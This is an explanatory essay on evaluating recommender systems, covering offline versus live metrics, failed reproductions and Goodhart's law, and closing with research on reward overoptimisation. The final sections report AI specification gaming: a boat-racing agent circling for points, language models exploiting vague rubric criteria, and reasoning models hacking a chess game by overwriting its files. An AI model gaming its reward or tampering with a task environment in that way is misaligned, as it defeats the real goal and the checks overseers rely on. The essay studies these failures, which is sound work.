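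*Big & Personal* (Amatriain, 2013), a paper from Netflix, reports that matrix factorisation alone had an RMSE of 0.8914. Blending it with a type of neural network reduced this to 0.88. Together, the two methods achieved about three-quarters of the winner's improvement over Cinematch. Netflix put both into use after adapting them to handle 5 billion ratings and incorporate new ones as they arrived.

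Netflix never used the final blend that won its prize. Amatriain and Basilico (2012), in *Netflix Recommendations*, gave the company's reasons, and FlowingData's *why 1m netflix algorithm never went to production* (2012) quotes the main one, that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". Netflix was also moving to streaming, where it could see what people played, and it cared more about choosing which titles to show them than about predicting star ratings. Amatriain and Basilico still called the prize "a great return on investment".

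Netflix assessed the new methods offline and decided they weren't worth adopting. It did not report a live test in which they failed, so this explanation doesn't show that customers would have been indifferent to the winning blend. There was also little accuracy left to gain, because people's ratings are inconsistent, which limits how well any program can predict them. Amatriain notes that this limit was fairly close to the prize target.

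### What the logs leave out

Most recommendation research now predicts clicks, views or purchases instead of stars. A log of these choices depends heavily on what the old system showed people. Suppose a news site recommends one story to each of 1,000 readers, choosing story A 90% of the time and story B 10% of the time, at random:

| | Readers who saw it | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 900 | 90 | 10% |
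| Story B | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The log contains 120 clicks, 90 of them on A, so a recommender that always picks A gets 75% of the logged clicks right and one that always picks B gets 25%. On the live site, however, B would get three times as many clicks as A. Some of the people who clicked A might have preferred B, but they never saw it, so the offline test counts B as an error for all of them.

A recommender can often predict correctly that someone will read the day's biggest story, but that person would probably have found it on the front page anyway. Garcin, Faltings and colleagues found in *Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch* (2014) that recommending the most popular stories was the best strategy offline and the worst on the live site. A recommender that adapted to each reader's behavior during the visit raised the click-through rate (the share of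 recommendations that people click) by up to 35%, and visits became 2.5 times as long.

More data of the same kind wouldn't solve this, because the gaps in a log aren't random. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) compares ordinary offline tests with tests on much more complete data. For films, it uses MovieLens ratings and 51 users' stated interest in watching a large pool of suggestions. For short videos, it uses KuaiRec, which includes 1,411 people's reactions to almost all of 3,327 videos.

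They ranked about 100 versions of standard recommenders on both kinds of test and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

For MovieLens, τ was at best 0.29 when the aim was to find ten films a user would be very interested in, and 0.43 for lists of 100. A τ of 0.43 means the two tests rank about 72% of pairs of recommenders in the same order. For KuaiRec, τ was between −0.17 and −0.59, so the ordinary test tended to put the recommenders in the wrong order. The recommender that scored highest on the complete data had an NDCG of 0.672 there but roughly zero on the logs.

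The problem may be smaller than the KuaiRec result suggests. Parajuli and colleagues couldn't split that data by date, and they treated the share of a video that someone watched as a rating, which may have made some recommenders perform worse. The MovieLens result may be too optimistic because its pool of suggestions favoured popular films. The complete data also come from people reacting to items in a study, and they may behave differently on a live service.

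### Correcting for what people saw

If a company knows how likely its old system was to show each item, it can correct for this with inverse propensity scoring. Each logged result gets a weight, which is larger if the new system would show that item more often than the old one did:

estimated reward = (1 / n) × sum of (p_new / p_old) × r

Here n is the number of logged recommendations, and p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new and old systems would show the item. The reward r is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. For a system that always shows story B, each click on B gets a weight of 1 / 0.1 = 10 and each click on A gets 0. The 30 clicks on B give an estimate of 30 × 10 / 1,000, or 30%, which is B's actual click rate. For a system that shows the two stories equally often, the estimate is (90 × 0.5/0.9 + 30 × 0.5/0.1) / 1,000, or 20%.

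The method can't evaluate anything the old system never showed, and it is unreliable for things the old system rarely showed. If the site had shown B to only 10 of the 1,000 readers, about three would have clicked, and each click would have a weight of 100. One more or one fewer click would move the estimate by 10 percentage points.

This variance is much higher for lists. There are about 9 billion ways to choose and order five products from 100, so the log contains very few of the lists that a new system would show. If the new system is ten times as likely as the old one to choose the product in each of the five positions, that list gets a weight of 10⁵, or 100,000, and a handful of clicks can decide the result.

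Researchers often cap the weights to make the estimates more stable. But with a maximum weight of 5, the estimate for always showing B would fall from 30% to 15%. The cap reduces the credit for items that the new system shows much more often, and most of any improvement would come from those items. In *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018) looked for a suitable cap at the advertising company Criteo, where they wanted to detect improvements of 1%. In the test they examined, the cap had to be below 100 to keep the variance low enough, and above 10²³ to guarantee a small enough bias.

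One remedy is to scale up the estimate to compensate for the weight the limit removed. This assumes the missing part would have performed like the rest, which can be wrong. In an example from Gilotte and colleagues, a new system raises the reward from registered customers, who are 10% of the total, from 10 to 12. The reward from everyone else stays at 1, so the average rises from 1.9 to 2.1. But the limit removes 30% of the weight for registered customers and none for the others, so the scaled estimate is 1.8, which is lower than the old system's average of 1.9.

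They therefore tried scaling the estimates separately for different groups of situations, and then for each individual situation. They checked all the methods against 39 past online tests, which covered hundreds of billions of recommendations:

| Method | Correlation with live results | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Limited weights | −0.15 | 64% |
| Scaled overall | 0.24 | 33% |
| Scaled within groups | 0.36 | 28% |
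| Scaled for each situation | 0.49 | 16% |

Live tests confirmed only 56% of the improvements predicted by the best method, but that is still useful for deciding what to test. According to *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025), offline estimates usually eliminate most candidates, and the few that remain go on to live tests, which can take weeks and need millions of users. A false alarm wastes one live test, but a missed improvement may never reach users. An offline result alone gives researchers much weaker grounds for saying that one recommender is better than another.

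### Where offline measures matched live results

Offline and online results often have little or no correlation, according to *Recommender Systems* (2023), an introduction to the field. Most of the exceptions involve measures that a company designed around its own service.

Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2023), in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*, studied the social media platform ShareChat. They started from discounted cumulative gain (DCG), the total that NDCG divides by each user's maximum. Instead of using standard values for the positions, they used the chance that a user scrolls that far, and they corrected for how much exposure the old system had given each item. They show that this version gives an unbiased estimate of live results if:

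- the chance that someone sees an item depends only on its position;
- the response to an item doesn't depend on the items around it;
- one session doesn't affect the results of another;
- the old system had some chance of showing everything the new one would show.

In practice, the corrected DCG correlated strongly with live results over time even when some of these conditions didn't hold, but the normalised version did not. Normalising can reverse the order of two recommenders, as in this imaginary case with the standard position values. User 1 has one relevant item and user 2 has three:

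| | Recommender X: DCG | X: NDCG | Recommender Y: DCG | Y: NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.431 | 0.43 |
| User 2 | 0.500 | 0.23 | 1.631 | 0.77 |
| **Average** | 0.750 | 0.62 | 1.031 | 0.60 |

Y would probably get more clicks, but X has the higher NDCG because user 1's single item counts as much as all three of user 2's. Still, in ShareChat's live experiments, differences in NDCG and DCG both correctly predicted the direction of the change, though DCG could be better at detecting small improvements. Unusually, ShareChat can tell which posts a person viewed, because each one fills most of a phone's screen. MovieLens doesn't record which films the site showed people, so researchers who use it can't make the same correction.

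Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, looked for offline measures that predict both clicks and orders at OTTO, an online shop. They trained one model with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and orders. For two weeks in 2024, five random groups of customers each got recommendations made with a different setting of that balance, and each group saw about 5.3 million recommendations.

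Alongside recall at 20, they used a new measure, "order density", the share of correctly predicted clicks that led to an order. Suppose the log contains 1,000 clicks, the model has 400 of the clicked items in its top 20, and 20 of those 400 clicks led to orders. Recall is 40% and order density is 5%. Their product, 2%, is the share of all logged clicks that the model predicted and that led to an order.

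| Offline measure | Live result | Effect of a 1% rise in the offline measure |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at 20 | Click-through rate | +0.90% |
| Recall at 20 | Conversion (orders per click) | −0.20% |
| Order density at 20 | Conversion | +1.26% |
| Recall × order density | Units sold | +0.76% |

All four relationships were statistically significant, although the estimate for order density was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 2.19. Higher recall brought more clicks but made each click less likely to lead to a sale. Sales at OTTO still rose with recall because the extra clicks outweighed the lower conversion rate. Wilm and Normann compared only settings of one model at one shop. Models with different designs may differ in other ways that matter to customers, such as how strongly they favour popular products, so the same measures might not rank them correctly.

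Travel companies have had mixed results. *Applying deep learning to Airbnb search* (2019) reports that NDCG and bookings both rose over a series of new models, although the first neural network Airbnb put into service made no difference to bookings. At Booking.com, better predictions did not necessarily bring in more business, according to *150 successful machine learning models* (2019). Sometimes the old and new models agreed about most customers, so few people saw anything different. In other cases, a model got more clicks but no more bookings. A more accurate model could also lose sales if it took longer to respond, since conversion fell by about 0.5% when Booking.com deliberately made its pages about 30% slower.

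In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) tested 11 recommenders in six simulated environments. Offline scores correlated with simulated online performance, but gains in accuracy brought diminishing benefits. If real services behave similarly, offline tests would be good at rejecting bad recommenders but much worse at choosing between good ones. The recommenders' ranking also changed with the amount of initial data, so a result from a large service may not apply to a new one.

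### Measures beyond accuracy

A supermarket that recommends the milk you buy every week will usually be right but won't help you much. In *Being accurate is not enough* (2006), McNee, Riedl and Konstan argued that the focus on accuracy had harmed recommender research, because accuracy leaves out qualities such as novelty, diversity and usefulness. A user survey from around the same time supports part of this argument. Accuracy and diversity both contributed to satisfaction in that survey, as Maksai, Garcin and Faltings report in *Predicting Online Performance of News Recommender Systems Through Richer Evaluation Metrics* (2015).

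Maksai and colleagues then tested whether such qualities help predict clicks on news sites. They compared 17 offline measures, including several each for accuracy and diversity. Others covered serendipity, meaning that a recommendation is both unexpected and useful, and coverage, the share of the catalogue that a system ever recommends. The accuracy measures all correlated above 0.9 with one another, so replacing one with another would add little information.

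They used the measures to predict how a recommender's click-through rate would change over time. The table gives their prediction errors, where lower is better:

| Prediction uses | Swissinfo | Yahoo | Le Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 5.04 | 2.90 | 5.38 |
| Accuracy, diversity, serendipity and coverage | 2.03 | 1.79 | 2.35 |
| No measures, assuming a constant click rate | 4.58 | 2.45 | 10.01 |

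On two of the three sites, accuracy alone predicted the click rate less well than assuming the rate never changed. Adding the other three qualities reduced the error on every site. Novelty, as measured, contributed little, so the results support adding only some of the qualities that accuracy leaves out. The test also used clicks as the goal, not satisfaction.

Using several measures makes it harder to choose a winner. *Off-line vs. On-line Evaluation of Recommender Systems in Small E-commerce* (2018) scored 800 recommenders on a range of offline measures. For 547 of them, no other recommender was at least as good on every measure and better on one, so the scores alone couldn't rule them out. Choosing among them requires deciding how much weight to give each measure. Maksai and colleagues estimated these weights from a limited amount of live data and found that they differed between sites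 and between algorithms on the same site. A news site that wants to replace some of its live tests with offline measures therefore has to run a few live tests first, to learn which measures predict its own readers' clicks.

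## How much reported progress in recommendation was real?

Offline accuracy does not reliably predict what people will do on a live site, but a rise in it could still mean that researchers have become better at predicting logged choices. Papers on neural recommenders have reported such rises for years, and other researchers have checked them by rerunning the new methods alongside older ones.

### Neural methods against simple ones

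Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural recommenders published at four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They asked for any missing code or data and waited 30 days for replies, but could reproduce the results of only seven. Six of those seven often did worse than simple, carefully tuned methods.

One of the simple methods recommends items whose audience overlaps with that of items the person has already chosen. It measures the similarity of two items like this:

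similarity = shared users / (√(users of item 1 × users of item 2) + h)

The constant h matters a great deal because it sharply reduces similarities based on only a few viewers. Suppose two films have 100 and 25 viewers, and 20 people watched both. Two obscure films have one viewer each, the same person. With h = 0, the similarities are 0.40 for the first pair and 1 for the second, so the obscure pair looks like the better match because of a coincidence. With h = 50, the similarities are 0.20 and 0.02.

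The developers of a neural model called collaborative memory networks (CMN) had compared it with a version of this method that left out h, and reported that CMN did better on every measure. Once Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues had tuned the simple methods, CMN was not the best on any of its three datasets. On one of them, CMN put the withheld item in its top five 42% of the time, compared with 54% for a program that recommended the most popular items to everyone.

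Neural methods improved on one another but did not always beat nearest-neighbour methods. On a dataset of scientific articles that people had saved, a neural method from 2015 found 5.4% of the withheld articles in its first 50 recommendations, and one from 2018 found 7.7%, a gain of over 40%. A nearest-neighbour method that also used the articles' content found 18.4%.

Some of the reported gains came from errors. SpectralCF beat the best simple method by 50% on the film data its developers had shared, but their test set contained far more ratings of popular films than a random split would have produced. On new random splits, SpectralCF did slightly worse than recommending the most popular films to everyone. In the code for two other methods, test results determined when training stopped.

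The seventh method, Mult-VAE, beat the simple methods by 10% to 20%, but its lead over SLIM, a linear model from 2011, was much smaller. On Netflix data, its recall at 50 was 0.414 compared with SLIM's 0.400, and their NDCG was almost the same. So there was some progress, but much less than the papers had claimed. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), an extended study, found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

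### Old methods that nobody had tuned

Matrix factorisation, which helped win the Netflix Prize, was another victim of poor tuning. Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, looked at five years of papers that predicted the ratings in MovieLens 10M, a set of 10 million film ratings. They reran a Bayesian version of matrix factorisation, which averages over many plausible versions of the model, and then added information about when people gave ratings and which films they had rated. Lower errors are better:

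| Method | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Bayesian matrix factorisation, as an earlier paper reported it | 0.8197 |
| LLORMA, a new method from 2013 | 0.7815 |
| MRMA, the best new method, from 2017 | 0.7634 |
| Bayesian matrix factorisation, rerun | 0.7633 |
| The same, with timing and viewing information | 0.7485 |

The new methods published from 2013 to 2017 were only catching up with what an older one could already do, though a chart of their results would have shown steady progress. The extra information in the last row came from techniques that Netflix Prize contestants had developed about a decade earlier, and it reduced the error by nearly as much as the new methods had over those years.

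Tests of statistical significance didn't reveal that some methods were badly tuned. One paper gave its result for Bayesian matrix factorisation with a standard deviation of only 0.0004. The standard deviation measures how much the result varies when researchers repeat the same set-up, so it can be very small even when a method is badly tuned.

Rendle and colleagues blame incentives, because academics have little to publish when they get a better score from an old method. Netflix contestants could win with any method, so they kept improving plain matrix factorisation and cut its error from about 0.93 to 0.90.

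A second group at Google tested neural collaborative filtering, a popular replacement for matrix factorisation. Matrix factorisation multiplies a user's numbers by an item's and adds up the results, while neural collaborative filtering feeds both sets of numbers into a neural network that learns its own way of combining them. Such a network can in principle learn to multiply and add, so it seemed that it should do at least as well. In *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited*, Rendle, Krichene and colleagues (2020) repeated the original experiment with the same data and scoring. On MovieLens, matrix factorisation put the right item in the top ten 72.9% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the neural method. On data from Pinterest, the figures were 89.0% and 87.8%. In a separate experiment, they found that a network needs a lot of data and many parameters to learn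 multiplication accurately.

In an earlier check of the same neural method, a version of matrix factorisation called iALS scored only 71.1% on MovieLens, so even researchers looking for weak baselines may have undertuned their own. Rendle, Zhang and colleagues later tuned iALS for four benchmarks where it had reportedly done badly, and it beat every other method in at least half of the comparisons (*Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks*, 2021).

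The neural methods might also improve with more tuning, as Rendle and colleagues acknowledge. *Rethinking Neural vs. Matrix-Factorization Collaborative Filtering* (Xu, Ruan and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches mathematically and found that each has advantages under different conditions. The reruns therefore show that the original experiments gave little reason to think neural recommenders were better, but they don't prove that neural recommenders are worse.

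### Ranking 100 items instead of 10,000

Ranking a whole catalogue for every user takes a lot of computing, so many researchers have instead ranked the withheld item against a small random sample of other items, often about 100, and reported the usual metrics. *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, by Krichene and Rendle, showed that this can put recommenders in the wrong order.

Suppose a shop has 10,000 items. Recommender A always ranks the right item 50th. Recommender B ranks it first for 10% of customers and 2,000th for the rest. If each customer sees ten recommendations, A never shows the right item and B shows it to 10% of customers.

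A sampled evaluation compares the right item with only 100 random others. When A ranks the right item 50th of all 10,000 items, only 49 of the other 9,999 are above it, and the sample contains about 0.49 of those on average (100 × 49 / 9,999). The right item therefore nearly always comes first or second in the sample and is practically certain to be in the top ten. When B ranks it 2,000th, about 20 of the sampled items are above it, so it almost always misses the top ten.

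| | True top-10 hit rate | Sampled hit rate | Sampled hit rate, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender A | 0% | about 100% | 61% |
| Recommender B | 10% | about 10% | 10% |

Ranking in the top ten of the sample is roughly equivalent to ranking in the top 950 of the catalogue, which is further than any customer would scroll. Repeating the test with new samples would produce the same error.

The last column uses the simplest of Krichene and Rendle's corrections, which estimates the item's place in the full catalogue:

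estimated rank = 1 + (number of items − 1) × (sampled rank − 1) / sample size

An item that comes second in the sample gets an estimated rank of about 101 and no longer counts as a hit. But A still scores higher than B, because A's item comes first in 61% of samples and then gets an estimated rank of 1. A sample of 1,000 items would reduce A's corrected hit rate to less than 1% and put B ahead. Krichene and Rendle found that corrections helped on real data too. In their experiment with film ratings, the worst recommender scored best on the uncorrected metrics. But they recommend ranking the full catalogue whenever possible.

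The original test of neural collaborative filtering also ranked each withheld item against 100 random ones. Matrix factorisation's win in the rerun therefore refutes the original claim under the same kind of test, but it doesn't show which method would put more of the right items at the top of a full list.

### Learning from the future

Another common problem is leakage across time, where a recommender trains on data from after the event it has to predict. In a leave-one-out test, researchers withhold each user's last choice and train on everything else. This keeps each user's own choices in order, but different users make their last choices at different times. If one customer stopped using a shop in 2015, the training data may still include other people's purchases up to 2020. The recommender can then learn that people with similar tastes bought a phone released in 2018, and recommend that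 phone when predicting the customer's last purchase in 2015.

Ji, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation*, measured the effect of data leakage on four recommenders, using four datasets that each covered ten years. They tested the recommenders on choices from the fifth year and added the later years to the training data one at a time. All four recommended items that did not exist yet. In one run on Amazon music data, these items made up about 12% of one recommender's suggestions.

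Such suggestions can never be correct, so leakage can lower a score as well as raise it. Accuracy changed by between −38% and +90%, depending on the recommender, dataset and metric, and the ranking of the recommenders shifted as the researchers added later years to the training data. The largest gain came on the music data, where the later years increased the training data sixfold. Some of that gain probably came from having more examples, but a live recommender could not have had those examples.

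Researchers can prevent this leakage by choosing a single date, training on everything before it and testing on what comes after, but few do. In the 2026 survey by Mancino and colleagues, which covers 517 papers published up to 2024, 57% of the experiments split the data at random. Another 14.5% withheld each user's latest choice, which causes the leakage just described. Only 12.3% reserved a later portion of the data for testing, and some of these split each user's history separately, which can also cause leakage.

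How the data is split can also change which recommender ranks first. *Time to Split* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2025) compared leave-one-out tests with several versions of the single-date split on eight datasets and found that the splitting method could significantly affect the rankings. Even with a single date, researchers have to decide whether to test on each user's first choice after that date, the last one or all of them.

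### Removing the difficult users

Before splitting the data, researchers often remove users and items with little activity. The usual method, k-core filtering, removes every user and item with fewer than k interactions. Removing users can push some items below the limit, and vice versa, so researchers repeat the process until all remaining users and items have at least k interactions. MovieLens already includes only users who rated at least 20 films.

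Mancino and colleagues found this kind of filtering to be the most common way of preparing data. It can decide a comparison if one recommender needs a long history and another copes well without one. In this imaginary case, 80% of users have made fewer than five choices:

| | Recommender X | Recommender Y |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate for users with five or more choices | 30% | 20% |
| Hit rate for users with fewer than five | 5% | 10% |
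| All users | 10% | 12% |
| After removing users with fewer than five | 30% | 20% |

Filtering triples X's score and makes it the winner, though Y would serve most of the site's users better. Filtering before splitting can also leak information, because the withheld choices count towards the limit and so affect who stays in the data.

*Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML* (2025) describes earlier research in which requiring at least 10 or 30 interactions left only a fraction of the datasets usable. Papers filter their data in widely varying ways, so two results on a dataset with the same name may come from quite different groups of people.

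### Generative recommenders and the same old problems

Many recent recommenders are based on language models. A generative recommender gives every item a short code and learns to generate the code of the item a person will choose next. Researchers hoped that such models would work better for new users and new items, because they can use descriptions as well as logs.

*A Reproducibility Study of Cold-Start Recommendation in Generative Recommenders* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on three datasets under the same conditions. Accuracy held up fairly well for new users but fell sharply for items missing from the training data, and larger language models helped only slightly. Earlier papers had often changed model size, item codes and training method all at once, so readers couldn't tell which change had produced a gain.

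*Is Serving-Time Language-Model Inference Necessary for Recommendation?* (2026) retrained two generative recommenders, TIGER and LIGER, and got lower scores than their developers had published. Two differences weaken this as evidence that the published scores were exaggerated. The retrained models used different item descriptions, and the new test included people whose next item was missing from the training data, while LIGER's developers had reported results for those people separately. *Reproducibility Study of "XRec"* (2025) repeated experiments on XRec, a language model that explains recommendations in words. On Amazon book data, one of the methods XRec was supposed to improve on scored higher than XRec on one measure of the text.

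Practice has improved in some ways. More researchers share their code, and conferences now consider reproducibility when they choose papers. Gusak and colleagues treat ranking the full catalogue as best practice. Leakage across time has been harder to eliminate. Gusak and colleagues reviewed 75 papers from 2022 to 2024 on predicting a person's next choice, and found that 77% used leave-one-out tests and 16% split the data at a single date. An earlier review of 85 papers from 2017 to 2019, which covered recommendation more broadly, found that 12% split at a single date. Language-model recommenders have no standard way of splitting data, and in about 10% of the experiments on them that Mancino and colleagues examined, the paper didn't make clear how the data was split.

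### Gains that lasted in industry

Some gains did hold up in commercial use, including those from the contest methods Netflix adopted and from Airbnb's new search models. Companies also have much more data than most academics. The Netflix contest provided 100 million ratings, but Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that papers ten years later commonly used a few hundred thousand. Neural networks may need the larger datasets to show an advantage, and Rendle and colleagues allow for this in their criticism of neural collaborative filtering.

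These successes are weak evidence for the average published gain, because companies keep the methods that work on their own services and drop the rest. Companies also have to consider speed. According to Rendle and colleagues, neural collaborative filtering needs too much computation to choose items from a large catalogue on a live service. With matrix factorisation, fast search methods can find the best matches without scoring every item.

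## What happens when a proxy is optimised?

Better experiments can fix most of the errors in recommendation research, such as poorly tuned baselines or training on data from after the test period. Goodhart's law is a harder problem, because optimising a proxy can make it a worse measure of its target even when everyone calculates the score correctly.

### Goodhart's law

The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the 1970s, economists knew that the amount of money in an economy tended to move with spending and prices, and governments hoped to control inflation by controlling the money supply. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, Goodhart wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. For example, if a government restricts one kind of bank deposit, banks and their customers find other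 ways to hold and lend money, and the official money supply figure no longer shows how much people can spend.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in a 1997 article on audits of British universities, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That is a little too strong, since speech recognition error rates are still useful after decades as a target.

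*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that can make a proxy diverge from its target. These mechanisms often occur together.

The simplest form of Goodhart's law is *regressional*. It affects every inexact metric, because the scores are partly error and the highest one is usually due in part to luck. The winner of a short chess tournament is probably a strong player who also had a good week, and will tend to do less well in the next tournament. A recommender that ranks films by average rating may fill its top places with films that have only three ratings, all five stars.

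In the *extremal* case, the proxy follows its target over the usual range but not beyond it. Counting pieces is a decent guide to who is winning an ordinary chess game, but a program that captures everything it can will eventually take a piece and get checkmated. Similarly, someone who spends an hour on a video site instead of ten minutes has probably found something good, but someone who is still watching at four in the morning may wish they had stopped earlier.

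*Causal* failures happen when someone acts on a correlation and the action breaks it. Skilled StarCraft players give more commands per minute than beginners because practice has made them faster. If a developer rewards a program for giving commands, the program may click constantly without playing any better. Similarly, people who like an app tend to open it often, but a company can get people to open the app more by sending more notifications, without making them like it more.

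The *adversarial* mechanism involves others with their own aims. Online chess players can raise their ratings by getting friends to lose to them, and video creators may write misleading titles if a recommender rewards clicks. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

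### The best of 1,000 candidates

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate programs and wants the one with the highest true value, V, but can see only a score that includes an error, E:

score = V + E

Let V and E be independent and follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their variances add, so the score, V + E, has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6.

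This formula gives the part of the score that is real:

expected true value = score × variance of V / (variance of V + variance of E)

Here the variances are equal, so the winner's expected true value is about 2.3, half of its score, and the rest is luck.

| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value | Expected true value of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
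| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

Choosing by the score still helps, and a wider search keeps finding better programs. But the scores make progress look twice as fast as it is, and larger errors would exaggerate it further. If the error had three times the standard deviation of the true value, the top-scoring of 1,000 programs would score about 10.2 but have a true value of only about 1.0.

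### When a few errors are enormous

Very large errors almost never happen in a normal distribution. Suppose instead that one program in a hundred benefits from a bug in the scoring software, and that these bugs add anything from ten points to many thousands. Among 1,000 programs, about ten would have such a bug, and the winner would nearly always be the program whose bug added the most points. The number of points added is unrelated to how good the program is, so the winner's expected true value would be close to 0, about the same as that of a program chosen at random.

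Distributions in which extreme values are relatively common have "heavy tails". *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the gain from selection disappears as the required score, t, increases:

expected V, given that V + E is at least t → average V

The proof assumes that when two errors have a very large sum, the cause is almost always one huge error rather than two fairly large ones. Similarly, a very high score almost always comes from a huge error and an ordinary true value.

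Optimisation can also do harm. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), heavy-tailed errors can make the proxy and the goal negatively correlated among the highest scores. In the example with bugs, a program that scores 4 probably got there partly on merit, while one that scores 4,000 has a bug and is probably average. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises such results as showing that optimisation stays useful when the goal has the heavier tail, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail gets heavier.

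### Measuring the rise and fall

Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a network that predicts people's preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model optimises this proxy increasingly hard. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised answers for a proxy and checked them with the gold model.

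One of their methods was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, has the language model write n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, much like choosing the best of 1,000 programs. With both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed this formula:

gold score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1) / n)

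The distance d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the model would normally write. α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly it wears off. With hypothetical values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score would be 0.90 for the best of 10 answers and 1.18 for the best of 100. It would peak at 1.25 for the best of about 1,400, then drop to 1.16 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

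Normally distributed noise can't explain the fall, because the expected true value would keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the extremal mechanism. For instance, if the better answers in the training data are usually longer, a reward model may learn to reward length even when answers are already far too long. Larger reward models and more training data both led to higher gold scores. Collecting new judgements during training should also help, because the reward model would then be trained on the unusual answers that optimisation produces. But the gold model was a stand-in for people, so the experiment leaves out any difference between the choices people make when labelling answers and what they want.

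Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data:

achievable gain ∝ √(the smaller of ln M and K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K, which is d², is the amount of optimisation. Once K exceeds ln M, only more data can raise the limit, and only slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases √(ln M) by only 40%. The formula fitted well in tests across that range, which used a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For the smallest reward model, though, ln M fitted almost as well as √(ln M), so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The tests have not yet included human preferences.

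The same rise and fall occurs on open-ended tasks. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and a cheap AI judge rewarded the model for each criterion its answer met. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much also marked the model's answers to a separate set of questions.

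On medical questions, the weaker judge's score rose to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31% after about 240 steps and then declined. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Many rubrics shared vague criteria such as "well-organized", which a model can satisfy by opening every answer with a bulleted summary. The stronger judge is also an AI and may be consistently too harsh or too lenient, but that couldn't make its score fall while the weaker judge's score rose.

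Yang and colleagues tried to fix this by ignoring a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick would always earn a reward. On the science questions, ignoring about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. Even with this change, the score fell 16 points from its peak. Stopping ordinary training at its 67.5% peak would have given a better result, but a developer needs the stronger judge, which is expensive, to know when to stop.

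### A boat that never finished the race

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but they earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for making progress. OpenAI trained a program on the game's score, assuming the score would reflect how well it raced. The program found a place where it could go round in circles and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race.

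Google DeepMind (2020) uses the boat to illustrate the risks of reward shaping, which means giving a program small rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Such rewards can change which strategy is best. One safe design is to reward only changes in progress. If the boat gained a point for every ten metres forward and lost one for every ten metres back, a full circle would earn nothing.

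The boat stayed within the rules of its game, as did GPT-6 Astra when it exploited the overpowered card in Earthborne Rangers. Some language models have interfered with the game itself. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told models to beat a powerful chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 often hacked the game without encouragement, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them normal play wouldn't work. According to Fortune (2025), some models overwrote the game's files, and others used a copy of the engine to choose their moves.

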